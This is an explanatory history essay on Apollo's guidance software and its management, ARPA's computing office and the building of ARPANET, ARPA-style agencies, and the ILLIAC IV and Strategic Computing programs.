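By 1966 MIT was late in delivering programs to the simulators in Houston and Florida and to the companies building the spacecraft. *Bill Tindall, Master Integrator of Gemini and Apollo* (Goodman, 2023) describes how NASA intervened. Chris Kraft, a senior official in flight operations, sent Bill Tindall to Cambridge. Tindall was a NASA engineer who had led software work for Mercury and Gemini. Kraft gave the MIT laboratory a month to get moving and set up a board to control the software. From then on, nobody could change it without Kraft's approval.

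The programs also no longer fitted in the computer's memory. Tindall's work led to three meetings at which NASA and MIT decided what to remove, on 13 May 1966, 13 January 1967 and 28 August 1967. The participants called them "Black Fridays", although the last fell on a Monday. The arguments became emotional because people disagreed about which routines were essential. Tindall wanted to remove the "bells and whistles" and kept saying that "better is the enemy of good enough". The cuts made room for every routine that both sides eventually agreed was necessary.

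NASA also tightened its control in other ways. It approved a written specification before each program, and these specifications grew from one small volume for a flight in 1966 to six volumes for later flights. In late 1967 a NASA "Tiger Team" spent several days in Cambridge settling how the rendezvous displays should work. Better Scientific Software's *Celebrating Apollo's 50th Anniversary* adds that NASA eventually pressed MIT to adopt methods IBM had developed for managing large software projects.

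Former members of the laboratory agreed that they had needed this pressure. In the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Bill Tindall and Conflicts within Apollo* (2002), Ed Copps recalled a lunch at which Tindall bluntly told the engineers that they were wrecking the program. Copps said that the engineers had been arrogant, that they would have accepted such criticism from few other people, and that they could never have succeeded at their earlier pace. John Miller said the trouble over the software damaged relations so badly that NASA never again gave the laboratory such a role. Both men were recalling events from more than three decades earlier, but they are unlikely to have invented accounts that reflect so badly on themselves.

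Goodman gives Tindall much of the credit for the recovery, but the programmers also had more time to catch up. A fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, and the first crewed flight was delayed until October 1968. Tindall's role still matters to the question of what government needs. MIT had the expertise to write the programs, but NASA needed an employee who understood software well enough to challenge the experts and had enough authority to make them listen.

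### The people behind the programs

Many people contributed to the Apollo guidance software, though popular accounts often make Margaret Hamilton the central figure. Hamilton played a major role, leading the programmers of the command module's software and later directing all of the laboratory's flight software. Laning worked out the operating system with no earlier example to follow. Allan Klumpp designed the equations for the lunar landing, building on work by George Cherry, and Don Eyles wrote much of the landing code. Morris, drawing on Eyles's memoir, described the lunar module programmers as somewhat separate from Hamilton's group and less formal in their procedures.

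Formal controls kept the flight programs consistent, but much of the daily work was informal, and talented people often improved the programs by working around the rules. In a passage Morris quoted, Eyles described developing an improvement on his own and sending it to the simulators before asking for approval, so that it might already have supporters when NASA considered it. Programmers also discussed features directly with astronauts.

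Rankin described the staff as highly competent and well educated and considered their quality essential to the work, so the team can fairly be called elite. The team started small, but the laboratory expanded with the help of subcontractors, who took part in almost everything except direct administration.

### The engine shutdown on LM-1

The lunar module first flew on 22 January 1968, without a crew, on Apollo 5 (also called LM-1). Its computer started the descent engine for a planned burn of about 38 seconds but shut it off after a few seconds. A software routine that monitored thrust allowed a short time for it to build up. The thrust was still too low when that time ran out, so the routine treated the engine as failed and stopped it. Controllers in Houston switched off the onboard computer and achieved the main objectives by sending commands from the ground.

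Published accounts blamed the engine's slow start on fuel tanks that were only partly pressurised. Eyles later traced the delay to a decision made shortly before the flight. Engineers suspected that a fuel valve leaked, so they kept fuel out of the pipes leading to the engine until ignition, which meant the fuel had further to travel. The programmers could easily have allowed more time, but nobody told them about the change.

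For years, MIT had struggled to get current information about the spacecraft. Johnson and Giller report that engineers at other contractors did not like to release figures officially while they were still testing the equipment, so MIT's programmers telephoned people they knew and kept a book that separated verified data from figures they had picked up informally. This worked when somebody knew what to ask, but nobody at MIT knew to ask about the valve on LM-1.

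### The Apollo 11 alarms

During the first lunar landing, on 20 July 1969, the computer displayed five program alarms because it had more work than it could finish. Laning's operating system, the Executive, divided the work into jobs and gave each one a priority. The running job frequently checked whether a more urgent one was waiting. If so, the Executive saved the running job's data and switched. The lunar module's version could handle eight jobs at once. Each had its own block of memory, and up to five could have a larger block for mathematics.

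The longest job during the descent was SERVICER, which started every two seconds. It updated the spacecraft's position and speed, calculated steering and throttle commands, and refreshed the display. It had a low priority because such a long job would otherwise have delayed all the shorter ones.

The extra load came from the rendezvous radar, which the astronauts would need to find the command module if they abandoned the landing. The radar's angle sensors and the electronics that read them used separate electrical signals. Both signals alternated 800 times a second, but they were out of step by an amount that depended on when the crew had switched on the computer. On Apollo 11 the mismatch was close to the worst possible. The electronics could not determine the radar's two angles and sent the computer up to 6,400 false pulses a second for each. Every pulse took 11.7 microseconds to count,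 so the greatest possible loss was:

2 × 6,400 × 0.0000117 = 0.15, or 15% of the computer's time

Grumman, which built the lunar module, later tested the equipment and found a maximum loss of about 13%. Early in the descent, the computer had slightly more than that to spare. After the landing radar detected the surface, the extra calculations reduced the margin to about 13%, and when Buzz Aldrin called up another display, it fell to 10% or less. With a 10% margin, a 13% loss left the computer about 60 milliseconds short in every two-second cycle.

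Because SERVICER had low priority, it was the job that did not finish. The Executive kept starting new copies of it while unfinished ones still occupied memory, until no memory block was free. The Executive then displayed an alarm and restarted the software.

The landing continued despite the restarts because the programmers had added restart protection about a year earlier, mainly in case of a hardware fault or a brief loss of power. Each essential job recorded its progress at set points and resumed from the last of them after a restart. If a job added 1 to a stored number and then resumed from a point before the addition, it would add 1 twice. The programmers avoided this by having the job calculate the new value separately, record the point and only then replace the old number, a step it could safely repeat.

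A restart also kept only the newest copy of SERVICER and dropped non-essential jobs, including Aldrin's extra display, which ended the first overload. But in the next phase of the descent, the essential work alone left less than 10% of the computer's time free. Restarts could clear the backlog but not reduce the load, and three alarms came within 40 seconds. The alarms stopped when Neil Armstrong took manual control of the spacecraft's orientation, which gave the computer less to do.

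Partial manual control was always part of the plan, and the computer continued to manage the landing. I-Connect007 therefore rejects the story that the computer failed and Armstrong had to land without it. The alarms did distract the crew, however. Armstrong said afterwards that they had kept the crew's attention inside the cabin when the crew would normally have been studying the landing site.

The people in Houston mattered as much as the software. Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer, had recently helped review the computer's alarms. The reviewers had decided that a landing could continue after this type of alarm unless it came too often or the spacecraft left its planned path. With advice from Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT, Bales recommended continuing.

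The designers had prepared the software for failures they could not predict, but the wider organisation had already found this fault and left it uncorrected. Engineers had seen and documented it at the launch site while testing an earlier lunar module. The specification for the connection required the two signals to have the same frequency but did not mention keeping them in phase. George Silver of MIT heard the alarms on television and remembered the earlier tests. He got his explanation to MIT's representatives in Houston less than an hour before the astronauts left the Moon.

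Another error came closer to stopping the landing, although nobody noticed it then. According to its specification, the descent engine took 0.3 seconds to respond to a throttle command. Eyles corrected for only 0.2 seconds, because the simulated engine ran smoothly with that figure. The specification was out of date, because engineers had improved the engine so that it responded in about 0.075 seconds. Klumpp's analysis after Apollo 12 showed that correcting for the full 0.3 seconds would have made the thrust swing between its minimum and maximum, probably forcing an abort. An independent report by the contractor Bellcomm confirmed that the engine was faster than the programmers had assumed. The stronger claim, that following the specification would have prevented the landing, rests on the programmers' own analysis.

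Because of these problems, the program does not fully deserve its reputation for perfection. *Day Five* counts 2,502 hours of crewed flight without a hardware or software failure. That total excludes LM-1 and treats Apollo 11 as flawless because the faults lay in a radar connection and a specification. This narrow definition of failure makes the computer's record look better than that of the whole system.

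### Apollo's budget and its demand for chips

Rankin's $57 million for the guidance software was roughly 0.2% of Apollo's total cost, which NASA put in 1973 at about $25.4 billion. NASA's spending peaked at about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, and Apollo took most of it. This money made the laboratory's early mistakes easier to repair. When managers found they had underestimated the work, they could hire subcontractors and replace their computers with larger ones.

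Apollo also bought many integrated circuits, chips that combine several electronic components. Its computer was one of the first to use them. Eldon Hall, the computer's main designer, chose them in the early 1960s, when the technology was immature and its reliability uncertain. The version that flew to the Moon needed 2,800 chips, each with two logic gates. At that rate, the roughly 75 computers that Raytheon built would have needed about 210,000 chips, not counting spares.

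Historians often repeat an estimate that Apollo bought about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963. The industry was still so small that a single program could dominate it. The Air Force's Minuteman II missile program soon became another major customer. Apollo gave chip makers large early orders and a reason to improve reliability, but military demand would probably have supported the industry without Apollo.

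## ARPANET and the office that funded it

ARPANET came from ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which had a tiny staff and a director who needed to convince only one superior to start a project. Nobody set a deadline for it as Kennedy had for Apollo, and there was no Soviet network to overtake.

### An office with a spare computer

In 1961 the Air Force had a large computer, the Q-32, that it no longer needed. It had ordered the machine for a part of the SAGE air-defence system that it later cancelled. The Q-32 was at the System Development Corporation, a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, that wrote software for SAGE. That June the Pentagon's research office told ARPA to improve command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders, and ARPA took over the Q-32 along with this assignment. According to Living Internet's *IPTO*,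 the original mandate of the ARPA office that later funded ARPANET was to extend SAGE's work on computerised air defence to other military command systems.

Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, had broader plans. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, reports that he wanted the office to study the basic problems of computing and expected the results to help command and control eventually. In October 1962 J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist from the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), arrived to run the office. Most computer users at the time handed over a deck of punched cards and waited for the results. Licklider wanted people to work with computers directly, in a partnership he called "man-computer symbiosis". Ruina spent most of his time on missile defence, so Licklider could largely decide for himself what the office did.

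Licklider gave priority to time-sharing, a technique that lets many people use one computer at once by switching rapidly between their jobs. A 1961 study for ARPA on computers in command and control had not mentioned it, but eight of the first nine organisations the office funded were working on it. Licklider's preference sometimes held other work back. Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted a local computer for his research on interactive displays. Licklider had him connect a display to the Q-32, a computer hundreds of miles away, and Engelbart recalled the first year as very unproductive.

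### How the office spent its money

IPTO had $15 million for computing research in 1965, far more than any other federal office. This was still small for the Pentagon, since Polaris cost about $900 million in an average year. In the later 1960s, IPTO's Pentagon staff consisted of the director and a secretary.

According to the National Research Council, IPTO left nearly all decisions to its managers' judgment, whereas the National Science Foundation sent proposals to outside experts for review. A program manager usually needed approval only from the heads of IPTO and ARPA. The office funded teams rather than individuals, and its grants were large and lasted several years, so graduate students could rely on funding until they finished their degrees. Most of the grants went to a few centres, such as MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, because the office had no duty to spread its money around the country.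 Once a year, the office brought its researchers together to present and debate their results.

ARPA had no laboratories of its own and, unlike the Polaris office, did not advertise a new system of management. It made good use of existing powers to accept unsolicited proposals, award contracts without competition and hold money that did not expire at the end of the year. Charles Herzfeld, who directed ARPA from 1965 to 1967, said in DARPA's *Dr. Charles Herzfeld* (2007) that the agency could issue a funding order in one day. Each order still had to state what the work was for and how it would help defence. He also said that the main constraint was always finding good people to run the programs, and rarely money. Herzfeld and Taylor, whose interview supports much of the council's account, had both helped to run the agency, so their descriptions of it may be too flattering.

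Each director could also choose his successor, which kept the office to one line of thinking for a decade.

| Director | Years | Previous position | Main interest at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.C.R. Licklider | 1962–1964 | BBN | Time-sharing |
| Ivan Sutherland | 1964–1966 | MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory | Computer graphics |
| Robert Taylor | 1966–1969 | NASA | Networking |
| Lawrence Roberts | 1969–1973 | MIT's Lincoln Laboratory | Networking |

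Licklider's office and the groups it funded formed a small circle. BBN, his former employer, received money for time-sharing, and he later became director of Project MAC, the large time-sharing project at MIT that his office had funded. These ties helped him find talented people quickly, but they also left the system with little protection against a director with poor judgment or too much loyalty to his friends.

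The office funded artificial intelligence research from the beginning. Four of the first nine organisations it supported received money for this work, including groups under Allen Newell at Carnegie, John McCarthy at Stanford and Marvin Minsky at MIT. Licklider was careful not to promise the military early results. He had written in 1958 that machines would need 10 to 20 years before they could do much thinking of military value by themselves. The office later also supported parallel processing and microprocessor design. Some of its largest projects fell short of their goals, including the ILLIAC IV supercomputer and the Strategic Computing program of the 1980s.

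### Taylor's million dollars

Licklider described an "Intergalactic Network" of computers in a memo to his researchers in April 1963. According to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*, he postponed the network because time-sharing needed all his funding and attention. He also tried, without success, to interest AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system.

Taylor took up the idea in 1966. He had separate terminals for computers at MIT, at Berkeley and in Santa Monica, and the computers could not communicate with one another. The BBC's *And 'Lo!'* tells the usual story, in which Taylor went to see Herzfeld and left 20 minutes later with another $1 million in his budget, taken from missile defence.

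Herzfeld thought this version left out too much. In the interview *Charles Herzfeld*, he explained that he had overseen IPTO as deputy director, had met the leading researchers and had already agreed on the principles with Taylor. He had also run the missile-defence program. The Internet Hall of Fame's *How Pacific Island Missile Tests Helped Launch the Internet* (2012) recounts that radars and infrared sensors in the Pacific recorded every test missile as it fell back through the atmosphere, and that he knew how hard it was to handle the resulting data. The meeting was short because the two men had long been discussing the subject. Herzfeld added that an ARPA director could always pay for an exciting project by cancelling a duller one, a freedom that most officials with fixed budget lines do not have.

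### How packet switching works

A telephone call in the 1960s occupied a circuit from one end to the other until somebody hung up. This suited conversation but wasted capacity when computers used the line, because they send short bursts of data with long gaps between them. Packet switching lets many users share the same lines. Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), a report for DARPA by the firm that built the network, describes the steps:

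1. The sending computer, called a host, passes a message and its destination address to a small switching computer nearby.
2. The switching computer breaks the message into packets and puts the address on each one.
3. Each packet travels from one switching computer to the next until it reaches the one beside the destination.
4. That switching computer puts the message back together and delivers it.

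Suppose a message of 8,000 bits, about 1,000 characters, has to cross three lines in a row, each carrying 50,000 bits a second, as ARPANET's did. If every switching computer had to receive the whole message before sending it on, the message would take 8,000 / 50,000 = 0.16 seconds to cross each line and 0.48 seconds to cross all three.

If the message is divided into eight packets of 1,000 bits, each packet takes 0.02 seconds to send over each line, and a switching computer can forward the first packet while it receives the second. The first packet arrives after 0.06 seconds and the other seven follow at intervals of 0.02 seconds, so the whole message takes 0.06 + (7 × 0.02) = 0.20 seconds. The actual time would be slightly higher, because the addresses take up space and the switching computers need time to read them. Another user's short command can also be sent between two packets, without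 waiting for the whole message to pass.

Packets also reduce the amount of data that must be resent after an error. The sending equipment calculated a 24-bit check number from each packet's contents and attached it to the end. The receiving equipment repeated the calculation, and the receiving computer returned an acknowledgment only if the two numbers matched. If no acknowledgment came, the sender transmitted that packet again.

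### Baran, Davies and the story about nuclear war

Packet switching originated outside ARPA. In the early 1960s, Paul Baran worked out a detailed design for a communications network that would keep working after an enemy had destroyed many of its switches and lines. He did so at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute that then worked largely for the Air Force. His 1964 reports proposed dividing messages into blocks of up to 1,024 bits and letting each switch choose the next step of the route. Donald Davies independently reached a similar design at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in the mid-1960s and coined the term "packet". ARPANET's planners took notice when his group presented the design at a conference in October 1967. Roberts later said that the packet networks of the 1970s resembled Davies's 1965 design in nearly all respects.

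Neither man got the large network he wanted. AT&T did not believe in Baran's design. The Air Force was willing to build it, but the Pentagon would have given the work to the Defense Communications Agency. Baran thought that agency did not understand digital technology well enough and, by his own later account, advised the Air Force to wait. Davies's group built a network inside its laboratory, but the British authorities did not build the national network he had proposed. The American and British governments both had the idea and the engineers several years before ARPANET, but neither had an organisation both able and willing to use them.

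ARPA did not share Baran's purpose, which is probably the source of the popular story that the Pentagon built ARPANET to survive a nuclear war. According to Bolt Beranek and Newman, ARPA wanted to learn how to connect different kinds of computers and to make research more productive by letting people at one centre use the programs and machines at another. ARPA estimated in fiscal year 1969 that the country was spending more than twice as much on software as it needed to, because each computer centre had to recreate programs that others already had.

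The military still had a part in the decision. In an interview with History of Computer Communications, Taylor remembered telling Herzfeld first that a network would let experts in California and Massachusetts work together. He then mentioned that it might keep working when some of its parts failed, which would interest the Defense Department. Herzfeld told DARPA that ARPA built the network partly to help command and control in the long run and partly to help scientists. These recollections contradict both the nuclear-war story and the claim that ARPANET was a purely scientific project that the military happened to fund.

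### Building the network

According to Stanford University's *Bob Taylor's Profile*, Taylor recruited Roberts from Lincoln Laboratory to run the project. Roberts had become interested in networks during long conversations with Licklider on the way to a conference in November 1964. He had then worked on an ARPA-funded experiment that connected a computer at Lincoln Laboratory to the Q-32 by telephone line. The link showed that time-sharing computers needed only modest changes to communicate.

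Many ARPA-funded researchers did not want a network. Their computers were already busy, and they expected strangers to take up computing time while their own programmers did the extra work. At a 1967 meeting at the University of Michigan, they discussed a plan in which each centre's computer, or host, would dial the others and handle the network's traffic itself. Wesley Clark, a computer designer at Washington University, suggested putting a small computer between each host and the telephone line. These machines became the Interface Message Processors (IMPs), and each centre then had to connect its host to only one standard device.

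Clark's idea removed the best technical objection, but the centres were still reluctant to join. Roberts used the budget to press them, telling them that they would join and that ARPA would not buy them new computers until they had used up the computing resources available on the network. Long grants had given the researchers much freedom, but had also made the centres dependent on one office, which could force them to cooperate.

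In July 1968 ARPA invited firms to compete to build the IMPs and act as systems integrator. About a dozen bid, and BBN won. It began work in January 1969, using Honeywell minicomputers. The Good Science Project's account of the period argues that a research firm suited this work because it could carry out a long building project that an academic laboratory would have found difficult. BBN also had experienced programmers who had come from Lincoln Laboratory. The Network Analysis Corporation worked out which sites to connect directly, and AT&T supplied most of the lines on lease.

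BBN delivered the first IMP to the University of California, Los Angeles, around the start of September 1969. The Stanford Research Institute received theirs in October, the University of California, Santa Barbara, in November and the University of Utah in December. When a student in Los Angeles tried to log in to the Stanford computer, the system crashed after he sent "LO".

The IMPs could carry packets, but the hosts still needed shared rules, or protocols, for using them. ARPA left this to the Network Working Group, a loose collection of researchers and graduate students from the connected sites. The group made slow progress for a while, according to Bolt Beranek and Newman, but eventually produced working protocols and became a semi-official authority for approving them.

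ARPANET did not fully achieve its main aim of letting sites share programs and machines. BBN admitted in its own 1981 history that such sharing was still a research problem, partly because people at one site could not easily find out what the others offered. Electronic mail, which was not among the original objectives, became one of the most popular uses. A program office that judged ARPANET strictly by its written goals might have rated it poorly.

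### The handover and the change to TCP/IP

ARPA was a research agency and did not want to operate a working network indefinitely. It had expected a telephone company to take over, but AT&T declined when Roberts approached it. In July 1975 ARPA transferred control to the Defense Communications Agency, which Baran had not trusted to build his network. By then the design was complete, and BBN continued to run the network as a contractor.

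ARPANET was not yet the Internet. In *A history of the Arpanet*, his reading of the BBN report, Bortzmeyer (2026) stresses that it was a rather different network and not a smaller version of today's. ARPANET's IMPs took most of the responsibility for delivering messages intact. This became a problem when ARPA built other packet networks that used radio and satellites, where losses were more common. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design for connecting networks of different kinds, and it developed into two protocols:

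- The Internet Protocol (IP) gives every host an address and forwards packets from one network to another. It does not guarantee that they will arrive.
- The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the hosts. It numbers the data, puts it back in order and asks for anything missing to be sent again.

Under TCP/IP, any network that could carry packets could join, because the hosts corrected its errors. But every host needed new software, and many sites delayed installing it. The Defense Department could order a change that a voluntary group would have struggled to agree on, and it required TCP/IP from 1 January 1983. In the months before, ARPANET's managers briefly switched off the old protocol to show that they were serious. The military moved its own sites to a separate network later that year, and ARPANET closed in 1990.

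Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* concedes that something like the Internet might have been developed without ARPA, since scientists in several countries were working on similar ideas. It credits ARPA's money and flexible leadership with speeding up the work and putting the United States ahead. This is a sensible assessment, since ARPA's most distinctive contribution was to pay for a full-scale network and make reluctant people use it.

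### The demand for relevance

The conditions that had helped IPTO changed soon after the first ARPANET message. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording the following year, but officials had learned to expect questions about relevance. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

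Herzfeld considered the amendment dangerous because nobody can tell in advance which research will matter to defence. He saw it as a reaction to the Vietnam War, and particularly to the department's spending on social science. ARPANET is an imperfect example for his argument because it might have passed the amendment's test. Its planners had written a case for its military value, including savings on retraining staff who moved between different makes of computer. Early research on time-sharing or AI would have had more trouble passing.

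In August 1975, an ARPA official sent McCarthy a first reaction to his latest proposal, in a message preserved in SAILDART (1975), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Headquarters would not spend so much on formal reasoning, the official wrote, because work on mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". The request was also well above the available budget. Licklider, who had returned for a second term as director, received a copy. In 1963 he had funded McCarthy's research without having to promise a quick military use.

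George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, made researchers explain what they were trying to do, who would care and how anyone would know whether they had succeeded. Many research managers still admire his questions, but they are hardest to answer in a field as young as computing was in 1962.

Accounts differ on when the office ended. *Creating the Needed Interface*, a paper on IPTO's role between scientists and military officers, gives the office's dates in its title as 1962 to 1986. DARPA counts nearly 50 years, ending with a merger in 2010. The accounts differ largely because DARPA folded the original office into a new one in 1986, continued the work under several names and revived the old name in the early 2000s.

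### The ARPA model and its copies

Several governments have tried to reproduce ARPA's methods. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that such an agency must be flexible in hiring, contracting and moving money, and that its program directors must be able to design their own programs, choose projects without following reviewers' scores and manage the work closely after it begins.

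Azoulay and colleagues thought the model suited a particular kind of research, with a practical mission, on a technology still near the start of its S-curve, in a field where good ideas are not reaching the people who could develop them. The S-curve is the usual path of a technology, which improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. Packet switching met all three conditions in 1966. It had a practical purpose, the technology had barely begun, and the telephone company that could have developed it was not interested. By the same reasoning, the model has less to add where a technology is mature or companies are already investing heavily.

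Program directors at newer agencies tend to set frequent milestones and stop projects that miss them, while Licklider at IPTO gave a few trusted centres several years of steady money. ARPANET is therefore weak evidence for close management, since the office that funded it often managed loosely.

The copies have had mixed results:

- HSARPA, which Congress created for the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, never controlled much of the department's research money and had little influence.
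- ARPA-E, for energy, received its first money in 2009. Anna Goldstein, one of Azoulay's co-authors, and other colleagues compared 25 startups that it funded in 2010 with similar firms. The 25 produced more patents, but they did not raise more private money or survive more often than other clean-energy startups. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed closing the agency, and Congress kept it open. In 2025 the White House asked for a cut from $460 million to $200 million.
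- ARPA-H, for health, dates from 2022. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* reported the plan a year earlier: limited terms for the director, freedom to start and stop projects at short notice, and a culture close to DARPA's. The government dismissed its first director in February 2025.
- Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began work in 2023, after a long debate to which Bonvillian, King and colleagues, in *Visions of ARPA*, contributed. It is too young for a fair judgment of its results.

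The patent comparison is the most useful evidence here because it has a control group, but it covers few firms and only their early years. The political trouble is easier to see. Governments have copied ARPA's rules more successfully than they have recreated the political protection it had in the 1960s.

One objection to treating IPTO as a model is that it succeeded because of its time and its people. Herzfeld's testimony supports this. He said that during the Cold War his superiors asked ARPA to work on very long-term problems, and that congressional committees took a real interest in the technical content. Computing was also so new that $15 million a year could shape the field, and a director could know most of the important researchers personally. Later agencies cannot recreate those conditions by copying IPTO's rules. Hauben, however, argues in *Behind the Net* that the way ARPA managed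 its contractors was crucial to the network's success.

ARPA's other work in the same years suggests that both sides are partly right. Project AGILE, its counterinsurgency program in Vietnam and Thailand, answered to the same directors. Herzfeld visited Vietnam several times a year and studied the subject closely. He agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that the program had been star-crossed almost from the beginning, and said that ARPA neglected problems that were not mainly science and engineering. Before he left, he warned Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the United States would lose the war if it continued as it was, but McNamara was not interested.

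## DARPA computing programs that fell short

The office behind ARPANET also paid for ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer that cost nearly four times its estimate and had a quarter of its planned processors. Sutherland started it, Herzfeld supported it and Roberts stood by it as the costs rose. In the 1980s the agency, by then called DARPA, began the much larger Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years trying to produce machine intelligence and did not succeed.

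### ILLIAC IV

Most computers of the 1960s carried out one instruction at a time on one piece of data. Daniel Slotnick, a computer designer at the University of Illinois, wanted 256 processors to carry out the same instruction at once, each on its own data. This suits problems such as calculating airflow over a wing. An engineer can divide the air into small cells and give each processor different cells, because the same equations apply to all of them.

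The design helps much less when some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one processor, and processors can share 90% of the work evenly while the other 10% must run on one. With 64 processors, the program takes 10 + (90 / 64) ≈ 11.4 seconds, so it runs less than nine times as fast. With all 256, it would run only about 9.7 times as fast.

Gilliam, who writes histories of DARPA projects, bases his account of the project's start in 1965 on Slotnick's memoir. Sutherland proposed a small study first, but Slotnick refused. He had recently lost a similar project at Westinghouse, after its main sponsor in the Defense Department drowned and the replacement did not back it in the same way. To make sure that ARPA was serious, he demanded $2 million at the outset and $10 million in all. He had his contract a few weeks after writing the proposal. Sutherland remembered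 the start of the project differently. If Slotnick's account is right, the freedom to commit money quickly, which helped ARPANET, let the office skip a study that might have exposed this project's risks.

Three firms worked on competing versions for eight months before the Burroughs Corporation won the contract to build the machine, with Texas Instruments supplying the chips. Both companies had offered parts that were still under development. Texas Instruments could not produce its new 64-pin chip packages, which delayed the project by more than a year and cost it $4 million. Slotnick switched to ordinary 16-pin packages, so the engineers had to start again on the circuit boards and wiring, which became larger and more expensive. Burroughs then failed to make its thin-film memory work in the changing design, which added another year and $2 million. Slotnick replaced it with memory chips from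 the young firm Fairchild Semiconductor, over Burroughs's furious objections. In 1969, with costs still rising, the plan shrank from four groups of processors to one.

| | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256, in four groups | 64, in one group |
| Speed (operations a second) | 1 billion | 50 million to 300 million, depending on the source |
| Cost | $8 million | $31 million |
| Date | Early 1970 | Arrived April 1972; reliable from 1975 |

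The Computer History Museum's *Parallel Processing* gives the same costs as Gilliam, but a caption from the museum puts the final cost at $40 million. The reported speeds differ more. Gilliam writes that the machine reached a twentieth of its target speed, while the museum's *What Happened on September 7th* gives 200 million instructions and about 300 million operations a second. These figures may count different kinds of operation, or some may be theoretical maximums and others speeds in normal use.

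On the lower cost figure, each processor cost about $484,000 instead of the planned $31,000, more than 15 times as much. This comparison is a little unfair, because much of the money went on design work that four groups would have shared. A better comparison is with Seymour Cray's conventional CDC 7600, which the government could have bought instead. *It didnt make weather* (2026), a blog essay on the period's supercomputers, puts the price of a CDC 7600 at $5 million to $15 million.

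Student protest over the Vietnam War also made it hard to continue a defence project on the Illinois campus, and in January 1971 ARPA decided to send the machine to NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The machine completed its first successful runs there in 1973, but the staff needed two more years of repairs to make it reliable.

ILLIAC IV was then probably the fastest computer in the world for problems that suited it. Engineers used it to simulate aircraft designs that they would otherwise have tested in wind tunnels. It was also the first large computer with a semiconductor main memory, and the first with circuit boards designed with a computer's help. But it remained difficult to program until NASA replaced it in about 1981.

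According to Gilliam, the overruns strongly influenced Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's work on parallel computers in the 1980s. Squires gave new designs small budgets and increased the funding only as the designs were shown to scale. He also preferred to change one component of a system at a time, so engineers could tell how well the new part worked. Slotnick's team had changed the processors, chips, memory and software together, and trouble with one part repeatedly forced changes in others.

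### A pyramid with a timetable

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the later program. DARPA commissioned the history, argued with Roland and Shiman over who would control the findings, and eventually withdrew its funding. They never had full access to the agency's records and found many of their best documents in former employees' garages and attics. The book is more independent than most official histories, but it has gaps.

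Robert Kahn, the co-designer of TCP/IP, headed DARPA's computing office when its Strategic Computing initiative began in 1983. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation program, a national effort in advanced computing and AI, and many in Congress feared that Japan would overtake the United States. This rivalry helped the initiative get funding, much as Sputnik had helped Polaris.

Kahn pictured the plan as a pyramid. Services for making chips and equipping researchers formed the base, with microelectronics, new computer architectures and AI software layered above. Progress in each layer would make the next one possible, leading to machine intelligence at the top. The machines were meant to carry out ten billion instructions a second and, in Roland and Shiman's description, see, hear, speak and think like a human.

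Kahn considered research too unpredictable for a detailed schedule. But DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the armed services would not pay for a "technology base" without products and dates, so he insisted on a timetable and three military demonstrations. DARPA hoped to attract the Army with a robotic vehicle, the Air Force with a "pilot's associate" and the Navy with battle-management software, according to *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

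Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that the timetable called for computers to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place. All three demonstrations also needed expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. *ARPA and SCI*, a more sceptical review of the same book, quotes DARPA's targets of 30,000 rules per system and 12,000 rules applied a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

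Faster computers could increase speed, but people still had to write the rules. In the early 1970s, the developers of MYCIN, a medical expert system, needed 20 person-years to write 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years, so DARPA was counting on a much faster way to write them.

Scheduling several breakthroughs together also made the plan riskier, for the same reason that a PERT forecast is too optimistic when several paths are close to critical. If a system needs five independent advances, each with a 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is about 17%.

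### The three demonstrations

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was supposed to do jobs such as scouting across a minefield without a crew. It depended on computer vision, but researchers found no reliable way to turn camera data into a coherent picture of the surroundings. *ARPA and SCI* describes the program's vehicles as slow, expensive and easily confused by small differences in roads or scenery. DARPA cancelled the Army demonstration but kept supporting NavLab, a series of research vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. The NavLab vehicles never did what the 1983 plan had promised, though they were far more capable than any autonomous vehicle that existed when the program began. The third one used a Sparc laptop that had not come from Strategic Computing.

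The Pilot's Associate came closer to success. It would have combined five expert systems, for mission planning, aircraft condition, situation assessment, tactics and communication with the pilot. In 1986 McDonnell Aircraft received $8.8 million and Lockheed $13.2 million to develop versions. Both firms agreed to pay half of the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

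In March 1988 Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised a mission plan and advised on evasive action in a simulated cockpit. It took 180 minutes to do computing that a real flight would require in 30. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster parallel computers. After another successful demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force began preparing the system for combat conditions, but the project never produced a finished system. It left some useful components and experience in making several expert systems work together.

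The battle management program succeeded, giving the Navy two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. These systems did not have to interpret camera images or fit into a cockpit, and planning turned out to be one of the things expert systems did best.

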